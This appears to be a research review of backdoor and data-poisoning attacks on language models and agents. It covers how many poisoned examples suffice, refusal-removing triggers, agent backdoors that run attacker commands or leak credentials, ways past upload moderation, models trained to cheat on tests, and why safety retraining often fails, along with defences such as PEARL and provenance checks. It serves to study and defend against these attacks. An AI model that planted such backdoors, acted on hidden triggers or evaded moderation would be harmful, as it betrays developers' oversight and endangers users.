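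A linear classifier learns the trigger only because the poisoned examples shift an average. The attack's success then depends on πα², where π is the fraction of the data that is poisoned and α is the trigger's strength, so the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If the fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger. A network that learns its own features can build a detector for the trigger itself. Success then depends on πα⁴, so the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same drop in the fraction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger.

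The calculation helps explain why diluted poison can still work, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. If that number is fixed while the dataset grows 20-fold, the formula requires a trigger about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same, and the attack didn't weaken. They point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the remaining dilution. The simple classifier doesn't include that effect.

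### Fine-tuning a model to drop its refusals

The evidence on safety backdoors comes from the same paper's fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples at random with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. In one model they examined closely, 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 gave an attack success rate of 96% with the trigger and a refusal rate of 100% without it.

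They fitted a formula to the Llama results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and so does the effect of n. On this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that n has little effect.

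GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but the amount of clean data again made little difference. The researchers couldn't explain the gap because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. In the experiment with the language-switching backdoor, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Changing how strongly each example altered the weights moved that threshold from 20 to 90, a larger effect than using 100 times more clean data.

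The fine-tuning result has two limits. First, the "clean data" was ordinary, harmless conversations. The training data always included as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show what a large surplus of refusals would do. Second, the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came first and clean fine-tuning followed, the attack success rate eventually fell almost to zero, so an attacker who can poison only an early stage of training can't count on the backdoor lasting.

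### There is no universal threshold

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the finding about the number of poisoned examples, but with a much higher threshold. Its payload, meaning the behaviour that the trigger sets off, was a hidden tool call by an agent. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000. Near the threshold, random variation between training runs decided the outcome, and the usual measure of training progress did not predict it. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test of dilution than that of Souly and colleagues, which covered a hundredfold range.

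The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 paper on Llama-3-8B, reports attack success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the researchers poisoned, with the same model, trigger, clean data and number of poisoned examples. Most experiments choose the examples at random, so an attacker who chooses carefully may need fewer than the published thresholds suggest. A company that tests its own training process with randomly chosen poison could overestimate how safe it is.

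Larger models often seem easier to backdoor, though the pattern isn't consistent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *ToxScreen* (2026), backdoors that remove refusals worked on 72% to 82% of triggered requests in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but were weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. The larger models also answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests without the trigger, so they would probably have failed an ordinary audit. Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to losing its refusals, strongly resisted a different backdoor that made models misclassify text. A threshold measured for one behaviour therefore may not hold for another, even in the same model.

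### Preference data

An attacker who annotates preference data has a harder task than one who supplies fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how many comparisons such an annotator has to mislabel to install a backdoor. The annotator marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one when the prompt contains a trigger.

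Corrupting the reward model took little poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr measured how often the reward model scored the safer of two answers higher. Without poisoning, it did so about 75% of the time on prompts containing the trigger. Mislabelling 0.5% of the training data, or 212 comparisons, reduced this to 44%, so the model scored the more harmful answer higher slightly more often than not. Mislabelling 4% reduced it to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed roughly the same, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

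An attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, to get the backdoor into the final language model. This held for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Training a reward model first and then using it to train the language model makes the attack harder than poisoning fine-tuning data, because the attacker doesn't write the answers that the language model learns from. The language model has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it, so if the language model refuses nearly every time, there are few harmful answers to reinforce.

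More poisoned data helps the attacker in two ways. It puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning stage, which gives the model more chances to produce a harmful answer. It also widens the gap between the reward model's scores for harmful and harmless answers. An accuracy of 44% shows only that harmful answers score higher slightly more than half the time, and the difference in scores may be too small to change the language model much. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason why a small amount of poison may not be enough, which is that human annotators often disagree, so the training process has to tolerate a fair number of wrong labels.

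The attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. If the developer used different prompts, the trigger would not appear in that stage, and the attack would probably need more poisoned data or fail.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers tested different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between one's finding that percentages don't matter and the other's that an attacker needs 5%. Rando and Tramèr used one preference dataset and changed how much of it was poisoned, so the count and the percentage rose together. Their threshold could equally be 5% of the dataset or about 2,100 comparisons regardless of its size. In a dataset of a million comparisons, an attacker would need 50,000 bad labels in the first case and about 2,100 in the second. An experiment that held the number of bad labels fixed while adding clean comparisons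 could show which threshold is right.

Rando and Tramèr took one of their results as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. With 3% of the data poisoned, a second pass through the reinforcement learning data made the attack work, but less well than a single pass at 5%. The model saw about 2,550 poisoned prompts in two passes at 3%, compared with about 2,100 in one pass at 5%. This is a single comparison, though, and seeing the same prompt twice may teach a model less than seeing two different prompts.

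The papers' results conflict more directly on supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 5% or 10% of the data at this stage alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar harmful requests. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned backdoors did work on requests held out from the training data. They started from an already aligned model and checked that every poisoned answer complied, while Rando and Tramèr started from base models and used older, noisier conversations. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither team tested whether they do.

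### Poison at more than one stage

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that tens of examples can be enough. Preference training on clean data afterwards brought the rate close to zero.

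How much of the preference data had to be poisoned depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, poisoning 1.5% of the data gave the attack a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, poisoning even 5% had almost no effect. Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. Poisoning the fine-tuning data alone did not work either.

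This may change how to read the earlier 5% figure. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr had also used their poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. They state that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it almost never succeeded when only the reward model's data was poisoned. If the newer result is right, the attack is harder for an annotator whose labels reach only the reward model than Rando and Tramèr suggest, and a developer who checks each dataset separately could approve two that are dangerous together.

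Some newer reinforcement learning stages score answers by fixed rules, for example by running code to see whether it works, so annotators have no preference labels to corrupt.

### From web text to a finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the kind of test that Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The resulting agents run commands on a computer, and the trigger made them run a command chosen by the attacker. The study therefore again did not test whether a backdoor makes a model stop refusing harmful requests.

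The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary pattern that could occur in a user's own request. A dash means the team reported no such run.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training text (tokens) | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
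|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | – | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% | – |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% | – |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% | – |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% | – |
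| About 500,000 | 0.6 billion | 100 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| About 500,000 | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Here, 250 documents had no effect. The comparison with the earlier study isn't quite fair, because these documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. But even 2,500 of them, about 500,000 tokens in total, had almost no effect, although 420,000 tokens had been enough to produce gibberish in the earlier study. A backdoor that has to survive several rounds of clean training and then produce an exact command evidently needs far more poisoned data than one that only has to produce gibberish.

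The bottom three rows are the clearest evidence on model size, since all three models were trained on the same amounts of text and poison. The largest was the most vulnerable with either trigger. The runs with 50,000 documents fit neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage, but Hu and colleagues ran each only once. Even at the highest dose, where they trained each model three times, results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger varied from 24.4% to 83.5%.

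How the attacker wrote the documents also made a large difference. Two designs with the same share of poison gave 92.7% and 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. The weaker design followed the approach that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024, so their failure to plant a lasting safety backdoor may be due more to that design than to the protection alignment provides. Nobody appears to have tried the stronger design against refusals. It could still fail there, because alignment trains directly against harmful answers, while Hu and colleagues' clean training did not specifically teach the agent to reject the attacker's command.

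The backdoor was often barely visible right after pretraining, so a developer who tested only the base model could easily miss it. With the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining and on 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught it the format in which agents receive requests.

### Getting the documents into the training set

All these experiments start with the poisoned text already in the training set. A real attacker would have to publish more, because crawlers miss some pages and filters discard others. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much more for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of the comments they inserted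 into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt to comment on a random page will place the comment in the training set.

At that rate, 250 poisoned pages would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Their simulation didn't involve live websites, so it doesn't seem to account for moderators who delete spam. The target of 250 is also optimistic because it comes from the gibberish experiments, where the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

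Graf and colleagues also trained models on such comments, using text that favoured one company over another and had no trigger. The comments shifted the models' preferences, but larger models kept less of the shift after clean fine-tuning. The share that remained fell from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their agents, although Graf and colleagues' models were much smaller and the behaviour was a general bias. It is therefore unclear whether the largest commercial models would be easier or harder to poison through the web.

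## Why can safety retraining leave the backdoor in place?

A small amount of safety retraining repaired the overtly unaligned models that Cao and colleagues tested. Retraining works less reliably on a safety backdoor because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to train on harmful requests without it, and the backdoored model already refuses those. This training changes the triggered behaviour only to the extent that a request produces similar activations with and without the trigger.

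### How training on one input changes the response to another

All inputs pass through the same weights, so a change made for one input can alter the response to another. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for how one small step of retraining affects a backdoor:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η (G_b · G_r)

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, and η is the step size. L is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily gives the attacker's response to a triggered input. G_r is the gradient of the retraining loss, the direction of weight change that would most increase the model's errors on the retraining examples. G_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss.

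Training moves the weights against the gradient, so one step changes them by −ηG_r. If the step is small enough, the backdoor loss changes by roughly its own gradient, G_b, multiplied by that change, or −ηG_b · G_r. If G_b · G_r is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is close to zero, the backdoor barely changes, and if it is positive, harmless training makes the backdoor slightly stronger.

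The link with activations comes from how gradients arise inside the network. In a layer that multiplies its incoming activations a by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one input combines a with an error signal δ, which describes how the layer's output affects the loss. For two inputs, the product of the gradients is

(a₁ · a₂) × (δ₁ · δ₂)

Suppose the first input is a harmful request with the trigger and the second is the same request without it. The backdoor pushes the model towards an answer and the retraining pushes it towards a refusal, so the error signals tend to point in opposite directions, which makes the second factor negative. If the activations are similar, the first factor is large and positive, so the retraining erodes the backdoor. If they have little in common, the product is close to zero and the backdoor remains.

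The error signal is also small when the model already gives the right response, as a backdoored model does on nearly every re-alignment example from the start. An overtly unaligned model gets nearly all of these examples wrong, and no trigger separates them from the behaviour that needs to change. Both factors are therefore large for that model, which helps explain why so little re-alignment was enough.

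The formula covers a single small step. Retraining takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so the formula can't predict how much of a backdoor will remain at the end.

### Three levels of re-alignment

In 2023, Cao and colleagues planted backdoors in two Llama-2-chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each model they tried two conventional triggers and two intended to make the backdoor last longer. They then re-aligned every backdoored model at three levels, using more passes through the training examples at each higher level.

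Re-alignment mostly removed the conventional backdoors. Their attack success rates on AdvBench started between 72.3% and 98.3%. After the first level of re-alignment, the rates ranged from 0.7% on one version of the larger Llama model to 91.7% on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the second level, every rate was between 0% and 14.7%.

The more persistent backdoors did much better. The table gives AdvBench results for the strongest of them, along with each model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness scored from 1 to 10.

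| Model | Measure | Original | Backdoored | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Attack success rate | – | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | MT-Bench | 6.27 | 5.68 | 5.67 | 5.54 | 5.36 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Attack success rate | – | 99% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | MT-Bench | 6.65 | 6.05 | 5.48 | 5.14 | 4.98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Attack success rate | – | 96% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72% |
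| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MT-Bench | 8.43 | 7.98 | 7.99 | 7.64 | 7.69 |

After the second level, the attack still succeeded on 82% to 92% of requests. The third level reduced this to between 25% and 72%. Cao and colleagues report that the third level left the usefulness score 9% to 25% below the original model's, but planting the backdoor had already lowered it by 5% to 9%. Compared with the backdoored model, which is what a defender would start with, the third level lowered the score by about 4% to 18%. That is still a lot for the larger Llama model. A company that seriously suspected a backdoor might accept a 4% loss on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the backdoor would still work 72% of the time.

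A defender would also have trouble knowing when to stop re-alignment. The untriggered refusal rate on AdvBench was at least 99% before re-alignment and at every level afterwards. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 25.3% between the second and third levels, but a defender could not have detected that drop from the untriggered refusals.

The re-alignment examples also came from AdvBench, although they weren't the same requests as in the test. On the separate TDC requests, the strongest backdoor still worked 60%, 80% and 74% of the time after the third level, compared with 25.3%, 72% and 72% on AdvBench. With only 50 TDC requests, the small differences on the last two models could be chance. The gap on Llama-2-7b-chat is too large for that, and suggests that re-alignment worked on AdvBench partly because the test requests resembled the training examples.

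### Do shared activations explain the difference?

Cao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They recorded them at the last piece of text in each input and compared them using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no overlap. They compared a triggered request with the request alone, and then with the trigger alone.

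The table puts their results for the 25th layer of Llama-2-7b-chat beside the AdvBench attack success rates for the same four backdoors.

| Backdoor | Similarity to request alone | Similarity to trigger alone | Before re-alignment | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional A | 0.93 | 0.44 | 72.3% | 3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Conventional B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 94.7% | 42% | 2% | 0.7% |
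| Persistent A | 0.53 | 0.73 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 76% | 51.3% |
| Persistent B | 0.43 | 0.79 | 96.3% | 91% | 92% | 25.3% |

The model processed a request with a conventional trigger much like the plain request, whereas with a persistent trigger the activations resembled those for the trigger alone. The difference was already present at the 10th layer, where similarity to the plain request was 0.94 or 0.95 for the conventional backdoors and 0.71 or 0.72 for the persistent ones. For the first two levels of re-alignment, more of the backdoor survived when the triggered request resembled the plain one less, as expected from the product of activations.

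This is only a correlation. Cao and colleagues measured activations but never changed them, so they couldn't show that the low similarity protected the backdoor. The conventional and persistent backdoors also differed in other ways, including how much ordinary data was used to plant them, and the order of the two persistent backdoors reversed at the third level. Activations are also only one of the two factors in the product, and they don't report anything about the other, the error signals.

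A causal test would alter the activations for triggered inputs while keeping the trigger the same, then check whether re-alignment removed more of the backdoor. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary refusals by copying activations from an aligned model into a damaged one. Nobody seems to have tested a backdoor's persistence this way.

In Cao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, another open chat model from 2023, a conventional backdoor worked on 96.7% of requests at first and still worked on 40% after the third level. The triggered request remained closer to the plain request than to the trigger, so if re-alignment removed every backdoor dominated by the request, the final figure should have been much lower. The result fits better if survival is a matter of degree, with more of the backdoor surviving when the triggered request is less similar to the plain one. At the 25th layer that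 similarity was only 0.71, lower than for either conventional backdoor in Llama. But Vicuna was also trained differently, and one extra model can't show whether the training or the lower similarity explains the higher survival.

The explanation is plausible because the mathematics gives a reason for the pattern, but it isn't precise enough for a defender to use. Measuring the similarity requires the trigger, and a defender who had the trigger could instead train the model to refuse requests that contain it.

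### A re-test on newer models

Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are old models, and Li and colleagues found in 2026 that the result doesn't fully carry over to five small models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They planted one of the persistent backdoors in all five, then re-aligned each model with 50 harmful requests paired with refusals.

On Qwen-4B-Instruct, re-alignment cut the attack success rate from 56% to 6%. On the other four models, the rate was between 64% and 96% before re-alignment and between 72% and 100% afterwards. The rate rose from 82% to 88% on Llama-3B-Instruct, the only other instruction-trained model, so prior alignment alone doesn't determine whether re-alignment removes the backdoor.

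The increases were only 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four extra answers out of 50 test requests, so it is safer to conclude that there was no clear change. Li and colleagues interpret the increases as re-alignment making the backdoor stronger, which is possible under the formula above.

The oddest result came from the Llama-3B base model, which answered 10% of harmful requests without the trigger before re-alignment and all of them afterwards, although the only new training was on refusals. The test counted any reply without words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as an answer, so a model that produced nonsense would also have scored 100%. The retraining may have damaged this model, which would make the result weak evidence about the backdoor.

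Li and colleagues also describe re-aligning with refusals alone, whereas the original experiment by Cao and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the refusals for their Llama models. A better mixture might have removed more of the backdoor. Even so, a company can't take one successful repair as evidence that the same procedure will work on its next model.

### Survival through other kinds of training

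According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the 2024 "sleeper agents" research found that behaviour tied to a trigger could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on deliberately difficult prompts. Several 2026 experiments measured this survival, though most used backdoors that did something other than remove refusals.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before users talk to it. They planted it while training the model to write code, then retrained the model to sort news articles by topic. Before the retraining, the backdoor worked on every request well inside its trigger condition, and afterwards it still worked on about 40% of them. The retrained model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared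 with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor, so the owner would have seen nothing wrong in a normal performance check.

Although that retraining had nothing to do with safety or system prompts, it cut the backdoor's success rate by more than half, to 40%, which shows that unrelated tasks share enough of the network to interfere with one another. A 40% success rate is still dangerous, because an attacker may be able to repeat a request until it works.

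The experiment closest to a safety backdoor comes from decentralised training, in which several participants each hold part of a model and train it together. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* by Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), the attacker controlled one of four parts of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, while the other participants trained it on conversations about finance. Afterwards, the model answered 94% of unsafe requests that contained the trigger. The team then gave the model safety training, and it still answered just over 60% of them.

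The same safety training did remove the backdoor from a cruder version of the attack, so its success depended on how the attacker had planted the backdoor. A clean model trained on the same finance data also answered about 20% of the unsafe requests, so the backdoor does not account for all of the 94% and 60%. Both figures come from one very small model.

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters and tracked it through two further stages of training. The trigger made the software-fixing agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The team then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first with supervised fine-tuning on recordings of agents that had completed their tasks, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

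| Model | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes in the last column represent one input more or fewer. In a second test, where the trigger appeared early in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The team couldn't explain the increase or say whether it would happen again.

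Reinforcement learning probably did so little partly because the trigger never came up. The reward depended on whether the agent fixed the bug, so an agent with a dormant backdoor scored as well as one without it. Supervised fine-tuning didn't include the trigger either, but it trained the model to reproduce thousands of normal actions piece by piece, which seems to have disturbed the backdoor more.

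The team also measured how strongly the gradients for ordinary training opposed the backdoor before the developer's training began. The gradients opposed it in all three models, which is consistent with the backdoor's erosion. The 7-billion-parameter model started with the weakest opposition and the strongest backdoor, and kept the most of it. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the result agrees with the formula.

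The backdoor in the largest model would also have been easy to notice because planting it cut the share of benchmark coding tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who knew the clean model's score would have suspected a problem long before considering retraining.

Longer fine-tuning weakened the remaining backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a safety backdoor with continued clean training, but only after about 100,000 examples. There doesn't seem to be a general rule for whether later training removes a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that it could erase a backdoor, leave part of it or leave it intact. The study also lists "rerouting" as an outcome distinct from removal and survival.

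### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Retraining can do much better when the developer knows what the bad behaviour is. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEARL, a method that teaches a model to recover after it has begun a bad answer.

One explanation builds on Qi and colleagues' finding that safety alignment mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model may be very likely to open with a refusal, but if something gets it past the opening, it continues with the harmful answer. Ordinary safety training does little to fix this, because once a model usually refuses, almost all its answers in training begin well and it gets little practice at recovering from a bad opening.

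PEARL first collects bad answers from the misbehaving model, using a judge to pick out those that clearly show the unwanted behaviour. An optional short round of supervised fine-tuning follows. In the main stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt from scratch. It also receives some of the collected bad answers, cut off at random points, and writes several continuations of each. Only the new text earns a reward and affects the weights, so the model never learns to produce the bad openings.

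The training tries to maximise this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (π_θ(y | x, p) ÷ π_old(y | x, p)) × A(y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, the opening of a bad answer is p (empty when the model starts from scratch), and y is the text the model adds. E is the average over these cases. The fraction compares the probability of y under the current model, π_θ, with its probability under the slightly older version, π_old, that generated it. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference version, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The team set β to zero in one of their two main experiments, which removed the penalty.

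A(y), the advantage, is how much better y scored than the other continuations from the same starting point:

A(y) = (r − μ) ÷ σ

Here r is the reward for y, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The method caps extreme values. Suppose the model writes four continuations of one bad opening. Three recover (reward +1) and one keeps misbehaving (reward −1). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each recovery has an advantage of about 0.58 and the failure about −1.73. Training makes the recoveries more likely and the failure much less likely.

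PEARL discards a group if all four continuations earn the same reward, because there is nothing to compare. When every answer starts from scratch, a mostly repaired model succeeds nearly every time, so most groups contain no useful information. Starting from the bad openings produces a mixture of successes and failures for longer.

PEARL extends GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses the same advantages as PEARL but always starts from scratch. He et al. compared both methods with supervised fine-tuning on models they had trained to misbehave.

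One group of models cheated on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong answer when a cue in the prompt pointed to it. The team measured the exploit rate, the share of questions the model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. They tested OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B on 200 questions each and repeated the training for each method three times.

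They then tested how long the repair lasted by training the model further, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, as a company might do when adapting a model, or on up to 2,000 examples of the cheating itself.

| Exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B, after repair | After unrelated training | After 2,000 cheating examples | Qwen3-4B, after repair | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
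| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Before the repair, the exploit rates were 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.9% for Qwen3-4B. PEARL reduced them to 2% or less, which is below the 26.1% and 19.8% measured in the original models before they were trained to cheat. It also preserved their accuracy. On questions without a cue, GPT-OSS-20B scored 57.5% originally and 58.7% after PEARL.

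GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, whose exploit rate stayed at 74.8% while its accuracy without the cue fell to 25.1%. The model used the exploit so consistently that GRPO seldom had a better answer to reinforce. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed this and cut the exploit rate to 1.3%, slightly below PEARL's, but accuracy was only 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL.

The durability results only partly favour PEARL. On GPT-OSS-20B, unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate for every method, and PEARL ended lowest mainly because it had started lowest. Its advantage was more convincing after deliberate retraining on cheating, when its rate reached 21.8%, compared with about 35% for the other methods. But on Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples. He and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the behaviour. When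 the cue is known, supervised examples can target it directly.

### Repairing behaviour with no obvious trigger

PEARL did best on a second kind of misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful responses to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. About 29.5% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned.

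Because no particular cue set off the behaviour, the team could only use general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 3.8%. GRPO reduced it to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%, both after the optional first round of fine-tuning. When the team trained the repaired models on insecure code again, the rate rose after 18,000 examples to 14.8% for the model repaired with supervised fine-tuning, 6.3% with GRPO and 1.7% with PEARL.

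Part of PEARL's lead over GRPO came from extra computing, because PEARL generates up to three times as many practice answers. The team also compared the two methods with equal numbers of practice answers and without the first round of fine-tuning. In that comparison, the rate after 18,000 examples of insecure code was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL. PEARL still did better, but GRPO with ample computing was already far more durable than supervised fine-tuning.

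The bad openings alone don't explain PEARL's durability either. He and colleagues gave the same kind of openings to another model and taught it a fixed recovery with supervised fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 1.6%, almost as low as with PEARL, but rose to 12.5% after the 18,000 examples. It seems to matter that the model practises on continuations it wrote itself.

He and colleagues point out that all of this assumes somebody has already identified the bad behaviour. In the cheating experiment, the developer also knew the trigger, because every one of the 1,000 questions used in the repair contained a cue. Unlike an arbitrary secret trigger, the cues were readable hints that the original models sometimes followed anyway. The team did not test a backdoor that removes refusals.

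To apply PEARL to a safety backdoor in the same way, a defender would need harmful answers from the backdoored model, which it gives only when the trigger is present. The defender could instead write the openings of harmful answers by hand and train the model to recover from them. That wouldn't require the trigger, but the training would again use requests without it. Whether the model also recovered on triggered requests would probably depend on the same overlap in activations that limits ordinary re-alignment.

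## Can poisoning be stopped before or during training?

Safety retraining often misses a backdoor because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Keeping poisoned examples out of the training data would avoid that problem, since a developer can discard them without knowing the trigger. Developers also have an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues point out, they can inspect the dataset and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text. But each method of inspection relies on a particular signal that some poisoned data doesn't produce.

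### Where the data came from

A provenance record shows where each training document came from, who supplied it, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. It can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An unknown source or an unexplained change is a warning sign. Good records can expose tampering between collection and training. If a developer discovers a bad supplier, they also make it possible to find all other data from that supplier and every model trained on that data.

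Checking provenance does not catch poison that comes through a source the developer trusts. The poison could be in a comment on a reputable website or a short-lived edit to Wikipedia. It could also be in recordings of an agent that the developer made itself, since Boisvert and colleagues poisoned such recordings through the agent's environment. Provenance is therefore more useful for fine-tuning data from a few identifiable suppliers than for web text written by millions of strangers.

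### What uploaded files contain

Companies that offer fine-tuning can run each uploaded file through a moderation model that flags harmful content. This is a real obstacle to a simple safety backdoor, because the poisoned examples have to train the model to answer harmful requests. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, every poisoned example contained a harmful question and a harmful answer, so a moderation model that checked the answers would have had a good chance of flagging them.

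Moderation works less well when harmful examples are rare or don't look harmful. According to Li and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues got past content moderation by keeping the harmful share of an upload very small. The survey team also tested an attack by Xie and colleagues that uses only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. It cut refusal rates from 74% to 6% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 100% to 22% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The file contains nothing harmful for a content filter to detect, but an ordinary safety test would reveal the damage because the attack has no trigger.

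Another kind of filter is based on how each example affects the model. The survey describes SEAL, a method by Shen and colleagues that learns to give less weight to fine-tuning examples that conflict with a reference set of safe ones. This could catch some poisoned examples that look harmless. Like retraining, it may do worse on a safety backdoor, because learning to answer requests with the trigger may conflict very little with refusing requests without it.

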